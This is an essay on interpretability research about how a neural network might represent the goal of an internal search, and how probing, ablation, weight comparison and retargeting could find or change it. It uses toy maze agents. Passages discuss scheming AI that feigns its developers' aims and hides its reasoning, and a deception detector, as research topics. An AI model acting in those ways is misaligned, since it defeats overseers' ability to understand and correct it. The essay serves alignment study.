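# Finding the Goal of an Internal Search When It Is Spread Out or Computed on Demand

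## The hope of reading a goal from inside a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted by an automatic training process, rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain this behaviour by examining the computation inside the network. Some researchers in the field hope to find an internal search, which is a computation that considers possible actions or plans and picks one by how well it serves a goal. The goal is whatever determines which outcomes the network's action selection steers towards. Any such goal comes from training rather than from programmers, and the people who ran the training mostly learn about it by watching what the network does.

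The hope is to find the search inside a network, read off its goal, and change that goal if it is wrong, which would be better than only watching what the network does. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who trains small game-playing networks, described a version of this hope on the podcast AXRP (2025). He wants to learn how small networks represent long-term wants and translate them into action, then check whether the largest language models also have a "want machinery" somewhere. One of his test cases is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid.

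All of this is easiest if the goal sits in one readable place. It might not.

### What there is to look at

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Once training ends, they stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they differ from input to input, and they disappear after the run unless someone records them. The network computes in stages called layers. A simple layer takes the activations x from the previous layer and computes new ones, y = f(Wx + b), where W and b are weights and f is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of y is the activation of one neuron. In networks that process images or game boards, the neurons that compute the same feature at different positions form a channel.

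A trace of the goal could be in the weights, where it would always be present, or in the activations, where it would exist only during a run, or perhaps only during part of one.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of activations for each token. Every layer takes its input from this list, called the residual stream, and adds its output back into it. Because all the layers add to the same numbers, each layer's contribution is mixed with the rest.

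Attention heads move information from one token's residual stream to another's. For each token, a head computes three shorter lists of numbers: a query state, a key state and a value state. It then compares the query state q of the current token with the key state k of each token up to and including that one. Each token gets a share proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the length of the lists, and the shares add up to one. The head blends the value states in those shares, multiplies the result by another set of weights, and adds it to the current token's stream. For example, in the unfinished sentence "Anna lives in Oslo, so every morning she commutes within", a head at "within" might have a query state that matches the key state at "Oslo". It would then copy information about Oslo to "within", where it is needed to continue the sentence. The weights fix how the head compares tokens, but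 which token it copies from depends on the input.

A "component" is any part of a network that a researcher can measure or change separately, such as a neuron, a channel, a head or a whole layer.

### Reading and intervening

Static inspection means looking for a goal in the weights, or in activations recorded at one fixed point, without changing anything inside the network. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from the network's activations. For example, a researcher could record the activations of a network that plans driving routes on a thousand trips, then train a probe to predict the destination.

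A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. The forum post *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Researchers had trained probes that could predict "king safety" from its intermediate layers. But king safety correlates with other facts about a position, such as how many pieces are left on the board, and the probe may have picked up one of those instead.

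Finding out what the network uses requires interfering with it. Ablation removes or neutralises a component, often by setting its output to zero or to its average value, to see what the network can no longer do. If the route planner still follows roads competently after losing one attention head but no longer moves toward any particular destination, that head may be involved in directing the route to its goal. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those recorded in another to see what changes. For example, one could run the planner on a trip north and on a trip south, copy the head's activations from the northern run into the southern one, and see whether the route turns north.

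These tests are also hard to define because, as NicholasKees and janus point out, the features inside a network depend on one another. For example, it is hard to say what it would mean to make a chess network represent the king as safe without changing anything else it represents.

### What counts as an internal search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the usual starting point. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". If training produces a network that fits this definition, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer and its goal a "mesa-objective". This goal may differ from the criterion that training used to select the network.

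The definition of an optimizer concerns the structure of the computation, so good results aren't enough to meet it. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle but runs no search; its designer did the searching. Likewise, most image classifiers are produced by optimization but don't optimize anything themselves. One can describe any system as if it had an objective, but the best such description of a bottle cap is that it "aims" to behave like a bottle cap, which is uninformative.

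By contrast, A* (pronounced "A-star"), a standard algorithm for finding routes, clearly fits the definition. It keeps a list of places it could explore next. For each place n, it adds g(n), the length of the best route found so far from the start to n, to h(n), an estimate of the distance from n to the destination. It then extends the route with the smallest total, f(n) = g(n) + h(n), and repeats this until the destination has the smallest total on the list. If h(n) is the straight-line distance from n to the destination, the search mostly explores roads that lead roughly the right way.

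The goal of this search is a coordinate, which the programmer stored in a variable, probably with a descriptive name like "destination". Anyone can print the variable to see where the program is headed, or change its value to send the program somewhere else. The rest of the program needs no changes, because it calculates h from whatever coordinate the variable holds.

Requiring an optimizer's goal to be explicitly represented is a strong condition to put on a trained network, though it is a natural one with A* in mind. Suppose a network compares plans and picks the best one, but its standard of comparison is spread across hundreds of components. It is unclear whether this network meets the 2019 definition, but for somebody deciding whether it is safe to use, it matters just as much as one with an explicitly represented goal. It seems better to treat explicit representation as a property that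 an internal search may or may not have, not as part of the definition of a search.

### What the goal would be worth

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy case to show why an overseer would care about an agent's internal goal. An agent learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded in training for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward on every training maze, and the agent could learn either goal. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent with the first goal goes to a door, while an agent with the second goes just as competently to a red object. The second outcome worries people because nothing in the training record would have distinguished that agent from the first.

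Somebody who suspects the problem can test for it by building a maze with a blue door. Reading the goal from inside would be useful when nobody has thought of the right test, or when running it is too dangerous. It would also let an overseer predict behaviour in new situations because, as Hubinger and colleagues argue, a network that searches computes its actions from its own goal and no longer from the training criterion. They acknowledge assuming that search gives a network enough structure to have a coherent goal. They think this is reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such a goal.

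Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, wanted to go further and rewrite the goal. His slogan was "Just Retarget the Search", meaning to change a network's goal from inside while leaving its competence intact. The proposal assumes a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that the structure of the world pushes different minds towards the same concepts. If it holds, an advanced AI will have an internal concept for something worth aiming at, such as human values, the user's intent, or corrigibility (a readiness to accept correction). The proposal also assumes that training produces a general-purpose search that takes its goal as an input, the way A* takes a destination.

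Given both, the procedure is to identify the concept and the search, then rewire the search or set its input so that it targets that concept.

Wentworth listed complications himself. He thought people would more likely have to write the intended goal in the network's own "concept-language" than find it ready-made. They would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was still half-formed, to avoid ending up with a badly aimed system before anyone retargeted it. And he did not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be fatal.

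He claimed that it completely removes the hard problem of inner alignment, which is getting the network's own goal to match the training criterion. Hubinger and colleagues had separated this from outer alignment, which is getting the training criterion to match what people want. If one can set the goal directly, no inner problem is left, but the outer one remains because somebody still has to choose the goal.

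In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah made two objections. He doubted that the systems we care about will run a retargetable search, and he preferred schemes that still get some benefit from weak interpretability tools. For example, if two AI systems debate each other in front of a judge, even crude evidence that one of them is processing something about pathogens is useful to the other. Retargeting can't use evidence like that. This seems right to me only for the rewriting half of the plan, because an overseer who just wants a warning could do a lot with a partial reading of the goal.

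Shah also objected that, even in A* itself, changing the coordinate is enough only if the estimate h changes with it. Suppose the programmer had sped up the search by replacing the straight-line formula with a precomputed table of distances to the original destination. After someone edits the variable, the program stops only at the new destination, but the table still steers it towards the old one, so it wastes most of its effort there and may return a needlessly long route. Shah expected powerful searches to depend on estimates that are very specific to their goal, so that retargeting would mean changing those estimates too, and he saw no clear way to do that. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose shortcuts for judging whether a move helps to win would be useless if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible.

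Wentworth replied that a search can generate its own estimates. If routes through a maze are allowed to pass through walls, the problem becomes easier, and its answer for any pair of points is the straight-line distance. Such estimates depend on the surroundings and hardly at all on the goal. He also described a search that calls itself on subproblems, such as first finding a way to the motorway, and he wanted to retarget only the "outermost call" and leave the inner ones free. Shah granted that a trained network could plausibly have this design and that he had no very strong reason to expect retargeting to fail on it, though he still expected real systems to rely more on habits tuned to their training. Someone who inspects such a network halfway through a trip could easily mistake the subgoal "motorway" for the goal.

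### When there is no named variable

NicholasKees and janus point out that when a network has learned to search, nobody knows what form the goal takes or how it connects to the rest of the computation. In hand-written methods the form is known, but it varies even among them. In A* the goal is a coordinate, while in Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs, it is a function that scores positions.

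A learned search could be stranger than either. It might run over compressed concepts, much as chess masters remember a familiar group of pawns as one unit. It might search through constraints, such as the threats that any good chess move has to deal with, without listing complete plans. Or it might work on a simplified subproblem without referring to the full goal. A researcher who looks for a list of candidate routes with a score beside each could find nothing, even though the network is searching.

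Transformers add a further complication because, within a single pass, information moves only upward through the layers and no layer can run twice. NicholasKees and janus reason that if a search needs to score plans at several depths, training has to build the scoring machinery separately at each one. Even a fairly orderly search might therefore have its goal in several copies. The limit on reusing layers is looser for a model that writes out its reasoning, since it gets a new pass for every token.

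*"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* (Carlsmith, 2023), part of a longer report on AI systems that might fake good behaviour during training, describes a common habit of dividing an AI into a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine". The goal slot is a single, separable place that holds the goal and that the rest of the network uses. The engine includes the capacity for reasoning about means and ends, and the world model, which is the information a network uses to predict the state of its surroundings and how they respond to actions. On this tidy picture, if the contents of the slot change, the same engine smoothly pursues the new goal. Carlsmith calls it "a very open question" how far real networks divide up like this internally.

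More recent writing has not solved this problem. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) keeps retargeting as the last step of his plan, but he says the question of how networks represent the structure of their environment is wide open. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Richard Ngo proposes that a goal might be the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the world should be. He calls the idea "fairly inchoate".

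Someone looking for a goal therefore has to consider three arrangements. A stored goal sits in one place before the network needs it, like the coordinate in A*. A distributed goal is spread across many components, and no single component contains it. The network computes an on-demand goal, or a fact that the goal depends on, only when some input or internal event triggers the computation. This trigger is called a query here, and it is different from an attention head's query state.

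## Deciding what kind of goal representation to expect

Before looking for a goal inside a network, researchers should decide what would count as finding it. That depends on how the network represents the goal, which may not be clear from its behaviour.

### Three agents that behave alike

Suppose three agents walk through mazes on a ten-by-ten grid. In every training maze, the entrance is in the south-west corner, at (1,1), and the exit in the north-east corner, at (10,10). Only the walls change from maze to maze. All three agents take a shortest route to the exit and break ties the same way, so they behave identically in these mazes.

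The storing agent keeps the coordinate (10,10) in one place. At each step, it uses A* to plan a route to that coordinate, then takes the first step of the route.

The summing agent has 300 components and no stored coordinate for the exit. Each component scores every square the agent could step onto next. For example, one gives higher scores to squares with an opening to the east, and another gives lower scores to dead ends. The agent adds up the scores for each square s, V(s) = v₁(s) + v₂(s) + … + v₃₀₀(s), and moves to the square with the highest total. Suppose training has tuned the components so that V(s) always equals minus the smallest number of steps from s to the exit. The neighbouring square with the highest total is then always one step closer to the exit, so the agent follows a shortest route even though no single component identifies the exit.

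The deriving agent recomputes its destination at each step. It looks up the entrance's position, (x, y), computes the opposite corner, (11 − x, 11 − y), plans a route there with A*, takes one step and discards the coordinate.

An investigator who opened up these agents would see quite different things:

| | Storing agent | Summing agent | Deriving agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent sees a maze | The coordinate is already there | 300 separate tendencies, no coordinate | A rule, no coordinate |
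| During a step | The same coordinate throughout | Totals for the neighbouring squares only | A coordinate that appears partway through and then goes |
| After removing one component | If it held the coordinate, the agent still avoids walls but heads nowhere in particular | Different turns at a few junctions | If it belonged to the rule, the agent loses its direction |
| After overwriting the coordinate once with (3,7) | The agent goes to (3,7) | There is nothing to overwrite | One step towards (3,7), then back to the old route |
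| With the entrance moved to (1,10) | The agent goes to (10,10) | Hard to predict | The agent goes to (10,1) |

A probe would be no help on the training mazes. The exit never moves, so a probe that always outputs "(10,10)" gets a perfect score whatever the network contains. The investigator needs mazes in which the candidate goals are in different locations, or a second agent trained to reach another corner.

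What counts as finding the goal also differs among the three agents. For the storing agent, it means finding where the coordinate is stored and showing that putting a new coordinate there sends the agent somewhere new. For the summing agent, it means explaining how the components add up, well enough to predict V on an unfamiliar maze and which combined changes would move its peak to another square. The deriving agent computes its coordinate from the rule "go to the corner opposite the entrance", so finding the goal means finding that rule. An investigator who reported (10,10) as the goal would be wrong about every maze with a different entrance.

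Real networks can mix these arrangements. For example, a rule like the deriving agent's could involve hundreds of components, which would make the goal both distributed and computed on demand.

### Information that no part contains

Philosophers were arguing about cases like the summing agent decades before anyone could look for goals in a large language model. In *A Cure for the Common Code?* (1977), Daniel Dennett describes how the designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by telling him, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful to opponents, who could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet according to Dennett, nothing in the rival program amounted to the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

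*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) points out that quite different mechanisms could account for the designer's remark. The program might, for example, construct the goal while it runs. Suppose it has a rule that, in a certain kind of position, creates the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece. If that kind of position usually comes up early, the highest-rated piece will be the queen. An investigator would find no mention of queens in the rules but would find one by recording the program's memory during a game. Cummins set this case aside as boring because the program eventually writes the goal to memory. For an investigator, it is one of the more hopeful cases, and it closely resembles the deriving agent.

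Cummins was more interested in programs that never write down anything about the queen. A program can carry information in the order in which it does things. He imagined a fault-finding system that checks capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine, even if its memory doesn't record this. Similarly, a chess program might consider its lowest-rated pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. Because aggressive moves are harder to find in the opening, a program whose scoring rewards them will turn to the queen too soon.

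The information can also lie partly outside the program. Directions that list turns and houses to count will lead a driver to a particular address, but nobody could work out the address from them without a map or a drive. A chess program with weak tactics for controlling the centre might bring its queen out early because good opponents keep forcing it to, and Cummins remarks that early queen deployment is then really the opponent's goal. Similarly, an agent that just keeps its right hand on the wall will reach the exit of many mazes, but an investigator could search every component of the agent without finding anything about exits.

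Finally, the program might simply execute an instruction to deploy the queen early. Cummins did not think such a program believes that the queen should come out early. A rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching. He thought a system believes something only if it has a representation that it can use as a premise in reasoning and revise in light of evidence.

This distinction has practical consequences. Cummins compared a novice appliance repairer, who believes that an unplugged appliance won't start and infers that she should check the plug, with an expert who just checks it. The novice's method is slower and leads to different mistakes. Speed is less informative in a neural network, since every pass goes through the same layers, but mistakes may still help distinguish the two methods. If someone blocks the usual corridor, an agent that plans from a goal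 should look for another route, while one that executes practised turns may get stuck at the obstruction.

Information can also be more or less explicit. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh, in *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), proposed measuring explicitness by how much computation a system needs to extract the information. The numeral "5" gives a number explicitly, while "the fifth root of 3125" gives the same number less explicitly because the reader has to calculate it. The measure depends on the reader, since someone who has memorised the powers of five can recall the answer at once.

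By Kirsh's measure, all three maze agents contain the location of the exit, but some more explicitly than others. The storing agent has it ready to use, and the deriving agent needs two subtractions. To extract it from the summing agent, somebody would have to compute V for all 100 squares, which means adding up 30,000 numbers, and then find the highest total. The agent never does this because it only compares neighbouring squares.

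This matters for the choice of probe. A powerful probe might do all that adding itself and output the exit's location, which would falsely suggest that the agent uses a coordinate. A very simple probe could miss a coordinate that the network's later layers can easily decode. Ease of recovery may also be too weak a test by itself. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) keeps the idea that explicitness comes in degrees but adds a requirement on the structure of the representation.

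Ramsey, Stich and Garon drew a far more drastic conclusion from distributed networks in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They argued that everyday psychology treats beliefs and desires as "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" (quoted in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*). If a woman has two reasons for going to her office, for example, people assume that there is a fact about which one made her go this time.

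Their example was a small network that uses the same weights to judge whether each of sixteen sentences, such as "dogs have fur", is true. No part of the network stores only one sentence, so it seems to make no sense to ask which stored sentence produced a particular answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people do not have beliefs as everyday psychology understands them. The argument also applies to goals. If the summing agent had learned both to reach the exit and to avoid pits, and both tendencies used the same 300 components, there might be no answer to which one made it turn left.

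Critics responded with a model network that they thought showed distributed representations acting separately. Ramsey replied that whatever acted separately in that model was not truly distributed. A more practical reply is that information that shares weights may still separate in the activations, because a particular input can produce a pattern of activity that an investigator can copy or remove as a unit. Whether this happens for a given goal is an empirical question, and results from the sixteen-sentence network don't settle it for other networks.

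David Chalmers is more hopeful about describing networks in everyday psychological terms. In *Propositional Interpretability in AI* (2025), he argues that researchers should try to interpret AI systems through attitudes such as belief and desire, and sets them the challenge of "thought logging", or recording all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. Such a log need not record where in the network each attitude is represented. "Goal: reach the north-east corner" would be a fair entry for each of the maze agents as long as they stay in their training mazes. Someone who wanted to change the goal would still have to find out how the agent represents it.

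### Why a network might store its goal

The main reason to expect a stored goal is that the general-purpose search Wentworth hopes to retarget takes its goal as an input. Some part of the network must therefore carry the goal in a form the search can use. People seem able to search this way, since they can work out how to do jobs quite unlike any they have done before.

Wentworth also draws support from the fact that a search can call itself on subproblems. It can use the same procedure to plan a whole trip and its first leg, provided it can swap one destination for another. He expects training to favour a single reusable procedure because it needs fewer weights than many specialised ones. The spare weights can take many values without harming performance, so training has more networks of this kind to find.

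The subproblem argument is good evidence for a place in the network that holds the *current* destination, but weaker evidence for one that holds the final destination, which might exist only as a bias in whatever part of the network picks the subproblems. Shah raised a related difficulty in his exchange with Wentworth. If some part of the network chooses the search's goal, retargeting means replacing that part with a fixed goal. Shah asked why training would not already have done this, with a fixed goal of its own, if it did the network no harm. Wentworth answered that only the outermost call's goal should be fixed. Because the goals of the inner calls keep changing, an investigator who finds something that looks like a goal slot should check whether its contents stay the same after the network completes a subproblem.

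The saving in weights is also uncertain. Since a transformer can't repeat a layer within a pass, it can't reuse a procedure as efficiently as an ordinary program can. Wentworth himself has said he is sceptical, with low confidence, that general-purpose search makes networks more compact in current architectures.

Robustness is another reason to expect a separate goal. An agent that stores its goal apart from its map can learn about a new wall without changing the goal, and damage to the map is less likely to corrupt the goal. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that the world model should store its facts in a consistent format that the planner can read, because the planner may need almost any fact and nobody can say in advance which ones. If researchers worked out this format, they might be able to read the whole world model at once.

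According to the post, an agent's heuristics and goals probably have no such format, so researchers would have to decipher them one at a time. The post also acknowledges that the evidence for unified world models was mixed. A technique called ROME, which edits single facts in a language model, could make a model write as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, but the edited model did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. Edits to facts about cheese also failed to carry over to particular cheeses. The post suggests that more capable models may benefit more from integrating their knowledge. These edits date from 2022, so they are weak evidence about today's models.

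### Why it might not

Shah expected trained searches to rely on goal-specific shortcuts, partly because a network may only ever have one goal. This is true of the maze agents. Their exit is always at (10,10), so nothing in training rewards them for keeping the destination separate from their habits of turning.

Those who share Shah's view expect such shortcuts to make a search many times faster, so that a general search could not compete. They compare sorting a list by random shuffling with sorting it by quicksort. A list of ten items has 3,628,800 possible orders, so random shuffling takes millions of attempts on average, while quicksort needs about two dozen comparisons. But this example seems to support the other side at least as well, because quicksort is both efficient and retargetable. It is fast because it exploits the structure of sorting in general, and it can sort by price, date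 or name depending on which comparison it uses.

This fits Wentworth's reply that good shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with little free time benefits from choosing a time slot first, whether she is planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday. He adds that a system too specialised to handle new goals would not be generally intelligent, and that general systems are the ones to worry about. His critics answer that general systems are much better at some tasks than others. People can pursue unfamiliar goals, but not as well as they pursue goals they have practised.

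Much of this disagreement depends on how many goals the network had to pursue during training. An agent has to store its destination somewhere if it receives a new one in each maze, but not if the destination never changes. Investigators can often tell which case applies from the training records, before looking at any activations.

Belrose and Pope attack the idea of goal slots more directly in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They respond to the argument that training is likely to produce an AI that schemes, meaning that it pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. According to this argument, scheming is likely because many more goals would lead an AI to scheme than would not. Belrose and Pope object that this treats a goal as a separate thing that training picks from a large collection and puts into the AI. They prefer to understand goals through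 patterns of behaviour.

They argue that a goal slot would be inefficient, because training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules. They also doubt that an internal symbol for a goal would have to match anything definite in the world. Training has to produce a network that behaves well in the situations it is likely to encounter, and it can do that without giving any internal state a precise meaning.

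Wentworth accepted much of the point about internal symbols, though he expects training to push them towards real structures in the world. He rejected the argument about efficiency. Evolution shaped organisms as wholes rather than assembling them from separately evolved parts, yet they have many distinct organs, and training a network as a whole could produce separate parts in the same way. Belrose and Pope's side replied that "modularity" is too vague to be useful here, and that training algorithms act directly on behaviour.

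REINFORCE, one of these algorithms, illustrates the second point. After the network takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, the algorithm changes the weights in proportion to R·∇log π(a|s). Here π(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to the action, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction of weight change that raises it. The formula has no term for the network's goal, but it doesn't rule out a goal slot either. The storing, summing and deriving agents take the same actions on the training mazes and earn the same rewards, so reward alone doesn't favor any of them. Which kind of agent emerges must depend on which is easiest to reach from the starting weights.

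A network could also do without a stored goal by computing one at run time. Wentworth's case for search rests on compression, since a network that can search doesn't have to memorise a plan for every situation. One can apply the same reasoning to goals. A set of modular elements that produces a suitable goal from the surroundings and the network's current beliefs would be more compact than storing each goal separately.

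Defenders of fixed goals reply that the underlying goal stays the same. A person who wants to win will try to give checkmate in chess and to score in football, and they find it natural to describe this as one goal that she adapts to each game. Opponents say this confuses a goal with a process that generates goals, which would be like calling a language model a collection of sentences. Some of this is a dispute about words, but the two descriptions suggest different experiments. If the network adapts one underlying goal, then a single change should alter what it pursues in both chess and football. If modular elements generate the goals, it should be possible to change the goal in one game without changing it in the other.

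### Searches without goals and goals without mechanisms

Everything so far assumes that a network that searches has a goal for the investigator to find. Hudson questions this in *Searching for Searching for Search*, a post written mostly in 2022. A search can run over actions, over outcomes from which it works backwards, or over points in between, such as the chokepoints of a maze. Search methods also differ. One generates options at random and keeps the best, another repeatedly adjusts a single option, and binary search starts with every option and discards half of them each round.

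Hudson tries to define search broadly enough to include all of these and judges the result "useless" because it gives no guidance on what to look for in a network. A narrower definition risks missing what the network does. This risk is particularly serious because a single pass has a limited number of steps, so a network can only approximate an open-ended search with many heuristics.

Hudson adds that many of these methods would not involve a consistent goal. One step on his list is comparing options without scoring them, and these comparisons may be inconsistent. Suppose an agent prefers the north route to the east route, the east route to the south route, and the south route to the north route. It compares two routes, then compares the winner with the remaining one. If it starts with north and east, it goes south. If it starts with east and south, it goes north. This agent searches, but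 no scoring of the three routes could reproduce its choices, so there is no goal to read off or overwrite.

He suggests looking for smaller steps, such as evaluating, eliminating or modifying options, though he now thinks this only makes the problem somewhat easier. Even these steps can be hard to tell apart. For example, merging two options is equivalent to modifying one and eliminating the other. He concludes that looking for search may not be worth the effort, which seems too strong. Listing conceivable searches shows that some have no consistent goal, but not how often training produces those. A network that reliably gets to the exit of unfamiliar mazes probably makes comparisons that mostly fit together, or it would go round in circles more often.

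*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025) raises a different worry, which applies even to a network with perfectly consistent behaviour. "It wants to reach the exit" is an intentional description, which treats the system as having beliefs and desires. Interpretability researchers produce algorithmic descriptions, which explain how the system carries out a task. The post argues that nobody yet knows how the two kinds of description relate, and that researchers often assume the most convenient answer, that one internal variable matches one intentional state. This sometimes works. For example, researchers have found a direction in the activations of some language models that reliably triggers a refusal to answer.

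An intentional state might also consist of several simpler ones, and only those might match anything in the mechanism. A network might represent the same fact in three slightly different ways and use one or another depending on how a user phrases the question. Or the state might be tacit, meaning that it emerges from many simple operations without matching any of them. Similarly, in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to the state of their neighbours, small patterns called gliders travel across the grid although they appear nowhere in the rules. If a goal is tacit, looking for the part that contains it could be what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake, like that of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is.

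The post proposes breaking a complicated state into capabilities that researchers can study separately. For strategic deception, the post's main subject, these include modelling the world, the user and oneself, pursuing long-term goals, and hiding one's reasoning. If researchers can't understand a capability, they could still train a classifier on the activations to detect when the network is using it. According to the post, it isn't clear what the research programme should be if the important states turn out to be tacit.

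We can sometimes still find and change a tacit goal. In the summing agent, for example, we can calculate where V peaks and shift the peak by changing many components. The problem would be much harder with an agent whose behaviour nobody could predict by any method shorter than running it.

### Which tests to run first

The first test should be behavioural. The investigator lists the goals that would explain what the network has done so far, then puts it in situations where those goals would lead to different behaviour, such as a maze with its entrance in another corner. This test is usually easy to run, and later results from inside the network mean little without it, because there would be nothing to check them against. It can also prevent a wasted search. If an agent turns out to be following the right-hand wall, the exit was never its goal. If its choices go round in a circle, like those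 of the agent with three routes, a search for one consistent goal is likely to fail.

The investigator can next check the training records to see whether the goal varied. If it did and the input stated it, as when an agent receives a new destination each time, the agent probably stores the goal. If the agent had to infer the destination from cues, it may infer it again at every step. If the goal never changed, the arguments about shortcuts are strongest, and the investigator should plan for a distributed goal from the start.

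Looking for a stored goal first still makes sense, even when one seems unlikely, because the test needs only a few changes to the network and a clear success is hard to explain away. If overwriting one small group of activations sends the agent to whichever square the investigator chooses, from many starting points and in unfamiliar mazes, then that group holds something very like a destination. The investigator should let the agent keep running after the change, because an agent following a subgoal will soon move on to the next one, and an agent that computes its goal on demand will return to its old route after one step.

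If this fails, the investigator should look at other moments before looking at larger groups of components. An investigator who examines the deriving agent only at the start of a step will find no coordinate, and may wrongly conclude that its goal is distributed. Recording every layer throughout a run takes fairly little compute, while the number of possible groups grows very quickly. The summing agent's 300 components already form 44,850 pairs. The investigator therefore needs some reason to suspect particular groups before testing them, and the recordings may provide one.

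How long to keep looking for the goal depends on why someone wants to find it. An overseer who just wants a warning can use a classifier that detects when the network is pursuing something dangerous, even if nobody understands how the classifier works. Someone who intends to rewrite the goal needs to know what to change. In an agent that derives its goal on demand, that is the rule it derives the goal from.

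## Why inspecting components one at a time misses a distributed goal

An investigator who doesn't know how a network represents its goal will probably start with the quickest methods: comparing its weights with those of a similar network, training a probe on each layer, ranking individual components by how well they predict the suspected goal, and ablating the top few one by one. Every step except the ablation is static inspection. Each step relies on an assumption about where the goal is, and a distributed goal can make all of these assumptions false.

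### Comparing weights

If two networks have the same skills but different goals, the weights that differ between them should show where the goal is. This assumes that training can change a network's goal without changing much else.

*Trying to isolate objectives*, a forum post about networks trained by reward, describes a direct test. The author trained a network on reward A for long enough that it should have learned its surroundings thoroughly, then on a different reward, B, hoping that the second round would mostly change the goal. If W_A and W_B are the weights after each round, the change is Δ = W_B − W_A. If adding Δ makes a network seek B, subtracting it might make the network avoid B, so the author computed W* = W_A − Δ. The subtraction also damaged the network's skills. The author retrained W* briefly to recover them, but no aversion to B emerged.

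The post gives several reasons. The method assumes that the network works out its behaviour afresh from its goal and knowledge, but training can also adjust the behaviour directly. It also assumes that weights map onto goals linearly, so that a reversed change in the weights produces a reversed goal. The second round of training may also have changed other things, such as how much detail the world model keeps about different parts of the surroundings.

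This is weak evidence that the goal was not in Δ. The author wanted quick results and admits not taking enough care to make the two rewards unrelated. The brief retraining may also have erased a faint aversion. But the method would work poorly on a distributed goal even if carried out perfectly. Retraining the summing agent to reach another corner would probably change most of its 300 components a little, and the list of changes would not show which ones matter. An investigator would at least need to train another copy on A for just as long, to see how much the weights drift when the goal stays the same.

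The author suggests retraining several copies of the model on unrelated rewards and smoothing out the changes, so that the irrelevant ones cancel. A plain average would probably cancel the goal-related changes too, since they would also differ from copy to copy. Averaging the size of each weight's change might work better, and could show where the copies store their different goals if they all use the same place. A commenter proposed varying the goal within a task that requires search, such as chess with different rules for winning.

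### Probing one layer at a time

Probing layer by layer assumes that some layer contains the candidate goal in a form the probe can read, and that the network uses the goal in layers where the probe scores highly. In 2023, researchers tried this on networks that guide a mouse through mazes using an image of the whole maze.

The researchers reasoned that if a mouse reaches the cheese without backtracking, it must be using the cheese's location to choose its path. The location should therefore be readable wherever the network selects its actions. They had no method for finding that place, so they guessed it was in the middle or later layers.

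The study compared three networks with the same architecture. One had learned to find the cheese, another had learned to head for the top-right corner, and a third had random, untrained weights. It used two kinds of probe. One took a layer's activations across the whole image and predicted an object's coordinates. The other took the activations at one position at a time and predicted whether the object was there, a task on which guessing would score 0.5.

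In the middle and later layers, the probes located the cheese more accurately in the cheese-seeking network than in the other two. The researchers then added a red gem, which was irrelevant to reaching the cheese. In the later layers, the probes could still locate the cheese and the mouse, but they located the gem about as poorly as in the untrained network. The gem was also harder than the cheese to locate in the original image, which might explain some of the difference, but the mouse was even harder to locate there, and the probes located it easily in the later layers.

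The untrained network served as a control. Probes on it scored above 0.5 even though it had no goal, because its layers still passed on a transformed version of the image and shortcut connections carried the original image forward. If the researchers had looked only at the trained networks, they might have mistaken this information about the image for part of a goal.

The researchers originally treated probe scores as a stand-in for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the cheese's location C and activations A, it is I(C;A) = H(C) − H(C|A), where H(C) is the uncertainty about C and H(C|A) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader of A. A commenter pointed out that probe scores could not be a stand-in for this quantity, and the researchers published a correction. The network computes its activations from the image X,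 so they can't contain more information about the cheese's location than the image does (I(C;A) ≤ I(C;X)). Yet a probe may find the cheese more easily in the activations than in the image.

A probe measures usable information, which is how much better a particular kind of reader can predict C with the activations than without them. This resembles Kirsh's measure of explicitness. A rising score shows that the network has made the location easier to read, which is some evidence, but not proof, that it uses the location.

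The researchers also acknowledged that their scores could not distinguish a network that seeks cheese from one that avoids it, since both need the cheese's location. And the probes could not identify the corner-seeking network's goal, because the position of the top-right corner was readable in every network.

A probe with access to a whole layer can combine the parts of a goal spread across that layer. But if the parts are in different layers, the network has to bring them together first. In a transformer, the residual stream might do this, since every layer adds its output to it.

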